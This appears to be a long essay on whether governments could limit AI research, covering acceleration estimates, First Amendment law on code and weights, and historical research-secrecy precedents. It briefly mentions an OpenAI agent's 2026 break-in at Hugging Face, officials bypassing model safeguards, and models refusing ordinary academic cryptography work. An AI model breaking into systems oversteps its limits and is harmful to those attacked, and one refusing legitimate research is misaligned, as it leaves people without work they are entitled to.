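They set the return to research at 1, because the efficiency of methods and the resources spent on research have both grown about threefold a year. They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the same approach as the Rosetta Stone scale but different units. On this index, the effect of methods on ability is about 6.5, so the remaining term has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. Each extra point on the index would have to make research about 15 percent more productive.

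Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers said Claude had made them about four times as productive. That is probably an exaggeration, but even if it were right, the gain per point would be only

4^(1/16) − 1 ≈ 9 percent.

On these figures, AI's contribution to research was still too weak in September 2026 to sustain an acceleration. But the estimate is an average over about a year and a half, and the effect of each new point has probably grown. METR's later estimate of how much AI had sped up Anthropic's progress also suggests that the 9 percent figure is out of date.

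The 15 percent threshold is also uncertain. If methods improve tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, and research resources still grow threefold, the return to research is log(10) ÷ log(3), or about 2.1. The threshold then falls to about 7 percent, and the same 9 percent would exceed it. Research resources may also have grown faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Given these uncertainties, the calculation can't rule out an acceleration.

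Scale dependence could prevent a self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues compare two simple models, in which A is the quality of the methods and T is the computing power used in training:

ability = A × T

ability = (A or T, whichever is smaller) × T.

Better methods always help in the first model, but in the second they stop helping once A is larger than T, and only more computing power can raise ability further. A limit on training would then stop the acceleration even if AI systems kept inventing better methods. The second model is deliberately extreme, and it is doubtful, again, because researchers can change their aims. An AI system told to improve itself on a fixed number of chips would look for methods that work on those chips.

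In a METR test from July 2026, AI agents were not yet especially good at speeding up the training of a small language model. They found some cheap improvements at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. People's progress slowed much less, and each 1 percent gain in speed cost them roughly $2,500. The agents' result came from a single run, and more capable models have appeared since.

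### Testing progress at a fixed scale

Researchers could learn most by holding computing power constant and measuring how much models improve each year. Patel and Han (2026) did this at small scale in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They combined public training recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025 and trained models with up to 10^19 FLOP. Over the six years, better data produced a 12-fold gain in efficiency and better recipes a 3.7-fold gain. Together they improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year. At that rate, a hundredfold reduction in the computing power needed for the same performance would take about ten years.

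The result could be too low for larger models. Patel and Han used fairly easy tests and left out later phases of training, which have produced much of the recent progress. They also note that many recipe improvements mainly made larger runs possible by keeping training from breaking down, a benefit that a small experiment doesn't measure. But better data might matter less for large models, which can learn from messier text.

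If better data drives much of AI progress, a research ban aimed at new equations would miss that progress. To cover it, inspectors would have to judge work such as filtering web pages, which many companies do for ordinary reasons.

A government could repeat the experiment at 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Even the larger run would take less than two weeks on 1,000 H100 chips, so testing new methods every year would be affordable. If models trained with 10^24 FLOP kept improving as though their computing power tripled each year, a fixed limit would not be enough without restrictions on research. If the yearly gain were closer to a factor of 1.1, limits on chips might be enough for decades, unless somebody made another discovery like the transformer.

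The tests would need the best methods, but companies keep many of those secret. Cunningham and colleagues also want companies to publish how much computing power they have used to train models since 2024 and how they divide their research spending among people, experiments and AI agents. They suggest an experiment in which a company randomly gives its teams different amounts of labour and computing power, perhaps with AI doing some of the work. Requiring teams to improve a model without ever using a larger training run would come closest to showing how researchers would respond to a legal limit.

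## May a government forbid the publication of mathematics and code?

If limits on chips prove too weak, a government might want to stop people from publishing better training methods. Most frontier developers are American, so the main legal obstacle is the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech". The Supreme Court has never decided whether the amendment covers software. Lower courts have ruled on code several times since the 1990s, and their rulings depend largely on whether a law restricts code because of what people can learn from it or because of what it makes a machine do.

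### Three early cases about code

The first disputes were about encryption, which the US government then regulated much like a weapon. Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish the code for an encryption algorithm, but export rules required him to get a licence first. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, sided with him. The majority held that source code, the version of a program that people write and read, was expressive as cryptographers used it, because they used it to state ideas and check one another's work. The dissenting judge called encryption source code "a building tool".

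*Bernstein*, often cited for the slogan "code is speech", binds no court today. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, then never reheard it because the dispute had become moot. Judge Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, still finds the opinion "illuminating", so lawyers can cite it for its reasoning.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a professor wanted to post encryption code on his website to show how computers work. The Sixth Circuit compared source code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. It held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that judges should consider the code's function when deciding whether a particular rule is constitutional.

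*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) was about a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The Second Circuit held that code is usually speech in the constitutional sense when one programmer writes it for another, but never when it is written as instructions to a computer. The court still upheld the ban on distributing the program because the law targeted the program's ability to unlock DVDs rather than any idea in it.

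The courts in both *Junger* and *Corley* called for intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to be substantially related to an important government interest. Governments often pass this test, but they usually fail strict scrutiny, which requires a law to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Judges generally apply strict scrutiny when a law singles out speech for its content, and intermediate scrutiny when it doesn't. For example, a city can limit the volume of all outdoor concerts, but not of jazz concerts alone.

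### The 2026 ruling on gun files

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for 3D-printing guns, including a plastic pistol with no serial number. New Jersey made it a crime to give unlicensed residents files that "may be used" to program a printer to make a gun. The company sued, and in February 2026 the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, ruled against it.

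Krause wrote for the court that the First Amendment can cover code, but not purely functional code that nobody uses or intends to use to express anything. Code isn't covered just because it could teach somebody something, just as nobody has a constitutional right to rob a bank because doing so would teach others how.

Judges in those states must now look at five features of the code. The company lost because its complaint said too little about its files for the court to apply the test, so nobody has yet seen how strict it is. For AI, it might work out like this:

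| What the court considers | Research paper with sample code | Training code running inside a company | Weights posted online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical nature | Source code | Code compiled for chips | Numbers that nobody can read directly |
| Use | People read and check it | A machine runs it | People run or modify the model |
| Who communicates with whom | Researcher to researchers | Programmer to machine | Developer to users and machines |
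| Purpose | To explain a method | To train a model | Mostly to do tasks |
| What it communicates | An idea | Little or nothing | Disputed |

The paper would probably count as speech but the private training run probably would not, so an American court would be much more likely to accept the MIRI draft's ban on running a prohibited experiment than its ban on giving a lecture about one. Most ideas about AI are of little use until somebody tests them, so a government could drop the ban on lectures and still slow the research considerably.

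Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) reports that the ruling improved technology companies' chances of winning protection for their code, even though Defense Distributed lost. The company has asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. The Court's docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026) shows that New Jersey filed its brief in opposition on 25 November. If the justices take the case, they could set a national rule on when code is speech.

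### Orders that stop publication in advance

The US government can punish some speech after the fact, such as an official passing military plans to a spy. It has much more trouble getting a prior restraint, an order that forbids publication in advance. The Supreme Court treated such orders as presumptively unconstitutional in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). It applied that presumption again in 1971, when the Nixon administration tried to stop the *New York Times* from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

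The government lost the Pentagon Papers case. Lawyers now quote the test from Justice Potter Stewart's concurring opinion, under which the government can block publication only if it will "surely" do the country or its people "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". Officials had already classified the Pentagon Papers, but that was not enough to stop their publication. Classifying an AI paper would therefore not, by itself, entitle the government to stop a journal from printing it.

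A paper on a dangerous training method could easily meet the requirement of irreparable damage, because nobody can recall an idea once it is published. Showing that the damage was direct and immediate would be much harder. Somebody would have to read the paper, write the code, find the chips and train a model, and the model would then have to do harm. The government could step in at any of these stages, so the better it controls chips, the weaker its legal case for suppressing papers. Its case would be strongest against a paper that showed how to quickly make dangerous models out of the ones people already have on their own computers.

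The word "surely" also makes the standard hard for the government to meet. If nobody can tell what a method will do until somebody has trained a large model with it, the government can't show that publishing it will surely cause a disaster. The publisher would then defend itself in court with the sceptics' main argument against regulating AI research.

### The Progressive and "born secret"

Only one court has directly considered whether the government can suppress a scientific idea that was secret from the moment somebody had it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called Restricted Data, which now includes all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons. This information is "born secret", meaning that it is secret without any official having to classify it, even if a professor works it out alone without government money. It stays secret until officials declassify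 it.

In 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to print "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It—Why We're Telling It". Its author, Howard Morland, had no security clearance and had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. A federal judge in Wisconsin ordered the magazine not to publish the article. He reasoned that the right to publish could not be absolute when the information was destructive enough to end all speech. He also noted that the Atomic Energy Act authorised such orders, whereas no statute had authorised one against the *New York Times* in the Pentagon Papers case.

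The magazine appealed. Before the appeals court could rule, a newspaper, the *Press Connection*, published a letter containing similar information, and the government dropped the case. *United States v. The Progressive* therefore binds no other court, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether the born-secret rule is constitutional.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, see the Atomic Energy Act as a ready precedent for classifying AI research. They also point out an important difference: the government had direct evidence of what a hydrogen bomb could do, while no AI system had shown comparable destructive power when they wrote. The OpenAI agent's break-in at Hugging Face in 2026 is better evidence that AI systems can do damage by themselves, but it would not help much in court because it doesn't show that any particular paper would lead to a catastrophe.

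It would also be harder to say which ideas about AI are born secret. "The design of atomic weapons" refers to something physicists can recognise. An AI version would need a phrase like "methods that significantly advance general-purpose AI", and a student who improved a training script at home might hold a state secret without knowing it. The Atomic Energy Act's criminal ban on disclosure covers people who intend to injure the United States or help a foreign country. A similar intent requirement would keep the student out of prison, but it would also protect anyone who published a dangerous method in good faith.

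### Patents and exports

The United States has other ways to keep technology secret, and they raise fewer constitutional problems because they mostly don't restrict publication. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office can order an inventor to keep an invention secret if a defence agency concludes that publishing the patent application would harm national security. The order lasts up to a year, the government can renew it, and the inventor can claim compensation. Congress first gave the patent office a power of this kind in 1917.

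Secrecy orders would cover little AI research, because they apply to people who seek patents. A company that wants to protect a training method can keep it as a trade secret, and a researcher who wants to share one can post it online without applying for a patent. American law also doesn't allow patents on abstract mathematics.

Export controls can restrict who sees technology and source code even inside the United States. Under the Export Administration Regulations, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign citizen there can count as exporting it to that person's country. This "deemed export" rule doesn't apply to permanent residents. A laboratory in California might need a licence to show a visiting Chinese engineer a file that an American colleague can open without one.

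The same regulations exempt fundamental research, meaning research in science, engineering or mathematics that people ordinarily publish and share widely. Researchers lose the exemption if they accept restrictions on publication for commercial or security reasons. Most information that is already public is also exempt. These exemptions make sense if the aim is to stop companies from leaking secrets to rival countries, but they don't suit a government that fears publication, because they free a university group that plans to publish a dangerous method from rules that a company keeping the same method secret would have to follow.

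Export law can quickly stop the release of a finished model. In June 2026 the Trump administration imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after their release. Officials had reportedly found ways to bypass the models' safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). The order restricted foreign access, but Anthropic shut the models down, perhaps because it could not reliably tell which users were foreign. Masnick (2026), in *The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models*, objected that the government was treating AI models like weapons. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

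### Are algorithms speech, or weights?

Whether such an order restricts speech depends partly on whether a model's weights are speech. Mark and Scher think they probably are not. The First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because people write them in readable languages such as Python, discuss them with colleagues and teach them in graduate courses. But nobody discusses a model's weights one by one. Weights are instructions to a machine, and Mark and Scher liken them to object code, the version of a program that only a computer is meant to read.

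The comparison supports their argument less than they suggest. They write that the Ninth Circuit declined to protect object code in *Bernstein*, but Krause points out that the court expressed no opinion on object code because it had no information about how people used such code to express ideas. In *Corley*, the Second Circuit presumed that object code was protected when one programmer shared it with another. Some scientists publish the weights of small models so that colleagues can study what the models have learned. Under the Third Circuit's test, a court might treat publishing those weights as speech even if it didn't treat the release of a commercial model that way.

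Michel Paradis, a lawyer who teaches at Columbia, reaches almost the opposite conclusion. In *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024), he argues that algorithms are mostly instructions, which courts let governments regulate fairly freely, but that a language model's weights represent a large collection of human speech that the developer has chosen and arranged.

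| | Mark and Scher | Paradis |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | Probably speech | Mostly instructions, so intermediate scrutiny |
| Weights of a language model | Probably not speech | Pure speech, so strict scrutiny |

Paradis relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court said that a social media company engages in expression when it curates other people's posts, even if algorithms do the work. He thinks choosing training data is similar, because a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer differently from one trained on MSNBC transcripts. The law professors Peter Salib and Alan Rozenshtein and their co-author Doni Bloomfield reply that no human writes a model's weights or can read them. Paradis answers that nobody can read the pits on a CD either, and that the First Amendment protects music regardless of what it means.

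Paradis seems right that being unreadable doesn't settle the matter. His argument works well against a law that bars certain opinions from the training data. It is weaker against a limit on computing power, because a limit of 10^24 FLOP applies equally to a model trained on Fox News and one trained on MSNBC. Paradis would also apply strict scrutiny to laws on a model's size, which he compares to laws on the resolution of an image. But a court could just as easily compare them to the limit on concert volume and apply intermediate scrutiny.

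### Why licences are easier to defend than secrecy

Mark and Scher distinguish a ban on publishing research from a licensing system for models. The ban would be a classic prior restraint and would have to meet the Pentagon Papers test. Licensing is an administrative prior restraint, which courts accept if the agency has clear standards and decides promptly, applicants can go to court, and the government bears the burden of justifying a refusal. If a court decided that releasing a model was speech, the Trump administration's reported practice of holding back models on unpublished criteria would probably fail for lack of clear standards.

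A licensing agency might refuse a model because it gives instructions for making biological weapons. A court could see that as a restriction on content and apply strict scrutiny. Mark and Scher think the government could still win, and cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). In that case, the Supreme Court allowed the government to stop a charity from teaching peaceful conflict resolution to two groups it had designated as terrorists, without proof that either was planning to attack the United States. A danger can therefore be somewhat speculative and still count as a compelling interest. Mark and Scher expect judges to be more receptive to arguments about biological weapons than to warnings about losing control of AI.

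Courts have also allowed governments to regulate software for what it does. In 2008, a federal judge refused to dismiss charges against an engineer accused of illegally exporting software that simulated nuclear reactions, even though the engineer argued that code is speech.

Mark and Scher support restrictions on dangerous AI, which is a reason for some caution about their optimism on licences and perhaps for giving more weight to their doubts about secrecy. MIRI's summary of the project, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025), presents the analysis as a starting point because Mark did most of the work and the subject is outside the MIRI team's expertise.

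### A right to compute

Some people argue that a limit on training would itself violate free speech, because people increasingly need computers to express themselves. Scientific American's *Does the First Amendment Confer a ‘Right to Compute’?* considers a law that bans training or using models above a certain size. Defenders could say the law restricts arithmetic and affects artists only incidentally. Opponents could reply that these models mainly produce text, pictures and music, so limiting computing in effect limits expression.

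The defenders seem to have the better argument as long as the limit is on training and people can still use existing models. A rule that stops a company from building a larger model leaves a novelist with plenty of ways to write. If the government also restricted how long people could run the models they already had, as some supporters of chip controls might eventually want, the opponents' argument would be much stronger.

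The blog post *LLMs and SCOTUS* goes further and argues that almost all AI regulation is illegal because AI output is speech, though it predicts that the Supreme Court will side with the government. A reader responds well in the comments that most proposed rules regulate conduct, such as safety testing and the handling of private data, and that conduct doesn't become immune from regulation just because it eventually leads to speech.

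State legislatures can create a right to compute without waiting for the courts. Montana did so in 2025 with a law that requires government restrictions on the private use of computing to be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest, which is the language of strict scrutiny. The law limits Montana's own government, but it could not stop Congress from limiting AI training nationwide, because federal law overrides state law.

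### Other AI cases in 2026

American courts have mostly faced easier questions than whether the government may ban a training method. A mother sued Character.AI, a chatbot company, over the death of her son, and in 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds. The case later settled, according to TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026), so no higher court ruled on whether a chatbot's words are speech. Barthold, who works at TechFreedom, argues in *AI and the First Amendment* (2026) that they are. *Silicon Speech* (Lensing, 2026) reports on a November 2026 debate among three First Amendment experts over how far the Constitution protects AI speech.

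Even laws that only require companies to publish information can raise First Amendment problems, because they compel speech. xAI is challenging California's AB 2013, which requires developers to disclose information about their training data. Sokhansanj and Arnold call California an early test case in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (2026). The case is now before the Ninth Circuit, and LawAI expects the result to depend on which level of scrutiny the judges apply. A broad win for xAI could make it easier for companies to challenge SB 53's publication requirements.

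Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon also produced First Amendment rulings. Anthropic argued that the government had punished it for publicly opposing the use of its models for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, as AEI's *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks* explains. Judge Rita Lin agreed that the punishment was illegal, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished Anthropic over AI safety refusals*. But a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel measure under a different law in September, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). Lin's ruling protects what a company says about its models but doesn't decide whether the models themselves are speech.

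### Vague bans and slow agencies

People who want to restrict research usually want a flexible law, because nobody can list dangerous methods in advance. American law makes that difficult because courts can strike down vague criminal laws, and an agency can't fill in the details unless Congress has clearly given it the power.

The gun-file case gives a useful test of vagueness, which is whether anyone can say what fact would make somebody guilty. Defense Distributed complained that nobody could know which files "may be used" to print a gun. Krause disagreed, because the law covered a narrow group of files, and whether each one could be used that way was a question of fact. A jury might struggle to answer that question in a close case, but it would know what it had to find out.

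The Sanders bill's phrase "could lead to" superintelligence does badly on this test. An expert can check a gun file by printing it, but nobody can check a training method in a similar way without building the system the bill is meant to prevent. A court might save the phrase by limiting it to the six traits the bill lists. The word "materially" in Article VIII would have the same problem if Congress copied it into a criminal law. A ban on training above a fixed number of FLOP would not have this problem.

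Congress could let an agency define the law's general terms. But in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a question of major economic or political importance. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. Mark and Scher conclude that no existing agency could classify AI research or license models in general. President Biden's order on AI relied on the Defense Production Act, which is mainly for securing military supplies. Nobody had challenged this use of the Act in court by the time President Trump revoked the order.

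Even an agency with clear authority would be slow, so a list of prohibited methods could be out of date before it took effect. The White House can take 90 days to review a proposed rule, public comment usually takes 30 to 60 days, and a review of the final version can take another 90. Together these steps can take seven or eight months, not counting the time officials need to write the rule and answer every comment. If the agency wants to send the same questions to ten or more companies, it needs a separate approval that can take over 200 days.

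Congress can waive most of these steps, and Mark and Scher urge it to. Rules about military or foreign affairs are already exempt from public comment, and agencies can skip it in emergencies. But without public comment, researchers could lose the chance to tell the agency that its definition covers, for example, much of medical imaging, and courts can still strike down a rule if the agency can't give good reasons for it.

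The First Amendment would still apply if the United States signed a treaty restricting publication. Since *Reid v. Covert* (1957), American courts have accepted that an international agreement can't give the government powers that the Constitution denies it. If the MIRI draft's Research Controls division prohibited a method, the United States would have promised to stop people from publishing it, but a judge could still refuse to enforce that promise.

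### Scientific freedom in Europe and China

Article 13 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights provides that scientific research "shall be free of constraint". But Article 52 allows limits on Charter rights if they are set by law, leave the essence of the right intact, and are necessary and proportionate to a genuine public interest. A European court would therefore weigh the danger of a method against the loss to science, without the strong American presumption against stopping publication in advance. An EU ban on publishing a few specific methods might survive where an American one failed, but a ban covering any improvement to frontier methods would be much harder to justify as proportionate.

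China's government faces less legal resistance, since Chinese courts can't strike down a law for violating the constitution. Its published AI rules deal mainly with content. They require AI systems to uphold "socialist core values" and forbid output that damages the national image, and officials review training data as well as answers, according to Paradis. The 2023 rules on generative AI exempt research that developers don't offer to the public, but the government could remove that exemption without worrying about a lawsuit. In negotiations over a joint ban, China could therefore make a more credible promise to suppress papers than the United States could. American negotiators would be safer offering limits on chips and training runs, which their courts are more likely to uphold.

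## Have limits on research held in other sciences?

Even if a research ban survived in court, it would fail if enough scientists ignored it. Since 1939, scientists in several fields have accepted limits on what they study or publish. These limits range from a rule that people have obeyed for decades to a treaty that one of its sponsors secretly broke from the start.

### Physicists and fission

Early in 1939, physicists learned that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron hits it. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, saw that if each split released more neutrons, a chain reaction might power a bomb. He asked colleagues abroad not to publish on the subject. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway, and the Americans then published too.

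Scientists were more willing to keep quiet once Europe was at war. The most important result they withheld concerned the moderator, the material a reactor needs to slow neutrons without absorbing many of them. In 1940 Enrico Fermi's group at Columbia University found that graphite, a cheap form of carbon, would work, and Szilard persuaded Fermi to keep the measurement secret. German physicists made a similar measurement, got the wrong answer and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. A history of classification that Mark and Scher quote suggests that the German programme might have gone quite differently if its scientists had seen the American result.

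That may overstate what secrecy achieved. Some historians think German army officials knew that impurities had spoiled the measurement, and chose heavy water because purer graphite looked too expensive.

The arrangement also had a gap at first. In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley published the discovery of neptunium, an element that led to the discovery of plutonium, and British scientists protested. American journal editors then agreed to send papers on fission to a committee before printing them. An editor could recognise a paper on fission without knowing what it would lead to. Authors didn't lose credit, since several withheld papers appeared in 1946 with their original dates.

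Secrecy could itself reveal the research, however. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped printing papers on fission, guessed why and wrote to Stalin. Soviet spies had already reported the bomb projects, but Flyorov inferred them from the missing papers.

### Recombinant DNA and the 14-day limit

In July 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg of Stanford asked colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses might spread cancer. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied until about 140 people met seven months later at Asilomar, in California, to agree on rules.

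The Asilomar rules let most experiments resume, with stricter containment for those with higher estimated risk, and kept a few off limits. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued similar guidelines for the scientists it funded. An inspector could check where the genes came from, which bacterium carried them and whether the culture exceeded 10 litres. Writing the guidelines required estimating the risks, but a scientist could follow the guidelines without predicting what an experiment would discover.

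In one known breach, in 1977, a San Francisco team racing to clone the insulin gene used a carrier molecule that NIH had not yet certified. Word spread, and a journalist at *Science* reported it. The team said it had destroyed the material. By the early 1980s NIH had exempted most experiments from its rules, because the feared dangers had not appeared.

Asilomar is good evidence that scientists will accept a short pause when they share the worry behind it and help write the rules that follow. It is weaker evidence that they would accept a long ban, since the strictest limits lasted seven months and biologists regained most of their freedom within a decade.

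A limit on embryo research has lasted much longer. In 1984 a British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended that nobody grow a human embryo in a laboratory for more than 14 days. At about 14 days a band of cells called the primitive streak appears, after which an embryo can normally no longer split into twins. Parliament made the limit law in 1990, and other countries adopted similar rules. A limit counted in days is clear even to people who disagree about when a human life begins. British laboratories also need a licence and get most of their embryos from fertility clinics, which inspectors already visit.

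For decades, the 14-day limit on embryo research was easy to obey because nobody knew how to keep an embryo alive that long in the laboratory. In 2016, teams in Britain and the United States kept embryos alive for 12 or 13 days and stopped the experiments to stay within the limit. Scientists immediately began asking for it to be extended. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research replaced its blanket ban with case-by-case review, and in 2024 Britain's fertility regulator recommended a new limit of 28 days.

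Researchers have also found a way around the limit by assembling stem cells into a structure that resembles an embryo but did not come from an egg and sperm, so a law about embryos may not apply. AI regulation has a similar problem when a rule covers training but developers get the same ability in another way.

### Gain-of-function research

Virologists have had much more trouble agreeing on what their limits cover. In 2011 two teams announced that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. A US advisory board asked them to leave out details, then changed its mind, and both papers appeared in 2012. The Dutch government required Ron Fouchier, one of the scientists, to get an export licence before he could send his final paper to an American journal. Flu researchers voluntarily paused such work for about a year.

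In October 2014, after safety lapses at government laboratories, the White House paused federal funding for "gain-of-function" research on influenza, SARS and MERS. The pause covered experiments reasonably expected to make these viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. NIH initially stopped around 20 projects, then let many continue, some because they helped to develop vaccines or track outbreaks. In December 2017, NIH replaced the pause with case-by-case review, which covered a handful of projects over the next few years.

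Applying the definition required people to predict an experiment's result, and they disagreed even after the result was known. In 2022 scientists at Boston University put the spike protein of the Omicron variant onto the original COVID virus. The hybrid killed 80 percent of the mice it infected. The original virus killed every mouse it infected, so the university said the work had made a virus less dangerous. Omicron alone killed none, so critics said the work had made one more dangerous. Both sides had the numbers right but compared the hybrid with different viruses. A law that forbids AI research to "greatly accelerate" progress would lead to the same dispute over what to compare against.

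President Trump's executive order of May 2025 used a broader definition. It stopped federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until officials wrote a new policy, and they missed the order's 120-day deadline. In July 2025 NIH suspended dozens of projects, including tuberculosis studies whose leaders said the work posed no unusual danger. Both pauses worked through grants. NIH could stop a project quickly because the scientists needed its money, but it had no such power over private companies or foreign laboratories.

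### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans biological weapons and the development or keeping of germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three official sponsors, but it had already set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that employed perhaps 30,000 people to develop weapons from diseases such as plague and smallpox.

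The treaty distinguished permitted work from banned work by its purpose, but a factory that can make vaccines can often make weapons, and no inspectors had the right to check. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth, but Western governments learned how large the Soviet weapons programme was only when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

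This is an awkward case for anyone who expects whistleblowers to expose secret AI research. For a staff of 30,000 to have even a 50 percent chance of producing no informant, each person's chance of talking would have to be

1 − 0.5^(1/30,000) ≈ 0.0023 percent,

or about 1 in 43,000. Real people don't decide independently, and many Biopreparat workers probably didn't know what their work was for. They also lived in a police state and could not easily leave it. Offers of asylum would help more where scientists can travel. But a large staff is not enough to make a secret leak.

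### Cryptography around 1980

Cryptography is closer to AI than any of these fields, because its dangerous results can be pure mathematics. Much of cryptography relies on calculations that are easy to do but hard to reverse. For example, multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from the product can take an impractical amount of computing. A mathematician who found a fast way to do this could describe it in a few pages and threaten systems all over the world.

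Until the 1970s the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had cryptography research largely to itself. That changed when academics invented public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. An NSA employee then warned an engineering society that a conference talk by Martin Hellman and other Stanford researchers could break export law, according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). Hellman took legal advice and went ahead with the talk.

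George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, applied to patent an encryption device. The patent office invoked the Invention Secrecy Act and forbade him to disclose the principles of his invention to anyone except federal agents (National Academies, *Scientific Communication and National Security*, 1982). Davida protested publicly, and the government withdrew the order within months.

Bobby Ray Inman, the NSA's director, then tried persuasion. In 1981 a study group that included academics recommended that authors send cryptography papers to the agency before publication. The NSA could ask for changes, but authors could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. Some researchers sent papers and others ignored the scheme, which gradually fell out of use. In 1989 the agency asked Xerox not to publish a paper by Ralph Merkle on fast encryption. Somebody gave a copy to the activist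 John Gilmore, who posted it online.

The scheme resembled the wartime committee on fission, but academic cryptographers had no common enemy, and many thought that publication made everyone safer because people should trust a code only after others have tried to break it. They also had colleagues abroad whose work the NSA could not review. By 1982 the National Academies had concluded that "security through secrecy" would discourage research and eventually weaken American security. In the 1990s the government relied on export rules instead, and relaxed them around 2000 after lawsuits such as Bernstein's and years of industry pressure.

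Secrecy worked better inside single institutions, where it kept one mathematical idea out of public research for four years and another for about sixteen. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British signals agency GCHQ, devised a form of public-key encryption in 1973. GCHQ kept it secret until 1997, but three academics at MIT found essentially the same method in 1977. IBM researchers knew of differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to attack codes, by 1974 and kept quiet at the NSA's request. Academics did not publish the technique until about 1990.

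### Weaknesses that AI found in 2026

AI companies were still publishing this kind of work in July 2026. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described a serious attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and an improved attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use.

On 5 December, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies had told the US government first, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said the findings posed no immediate threat and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics and can also withstand quantum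 computers. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards in the first half of 2027.

The talks behind the announcement had gone on since summer. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the relevant mathematics. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause, partly because it feared China would steal the work.

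All three did pause, according to two unnamed sources in *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report published by Geo News. Anthropic stopped in October and Google in November. The sources also said the NSA was considering whether to require security clearances and a right to see important findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal rules or who would enforce them.

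The NSA replied on 8 December that it was "not slowing down advances in technology" and was helping the companies resist foreign spies, The Straits Times reports in *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026). According to DiMolfetta's *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (2026), the agency did not say whether it had asked for a pause.

The same day, Anthropic banned customers from using Claude to develop new ways to break widely used cryptography or to solve the mathematical problems it relies on. The safeguards took effect immediately on its newest models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic bars Claude from being used to crack encryption*. Anthropic expected them to affect less than 0.006 percent of sessions on its Opus models but conceded that they might block legitimate work in number theory and on the design of new codes.

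Paul Grubbs, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, thinks such restrictions could be a catastrophe for public research. His *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (2026) reports that models had begun refusing to help colleagues with ordinary academic work they would have helped with weeks earlier. Grubbs expects large companies to negotiate exceptions that start-ups and universities won't get. Engineers who must replace weak cryptography also need to understand how it fails. Castro's *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (2026) similarly warns that limits on finding flaws could leave Americans more exposed to attack.

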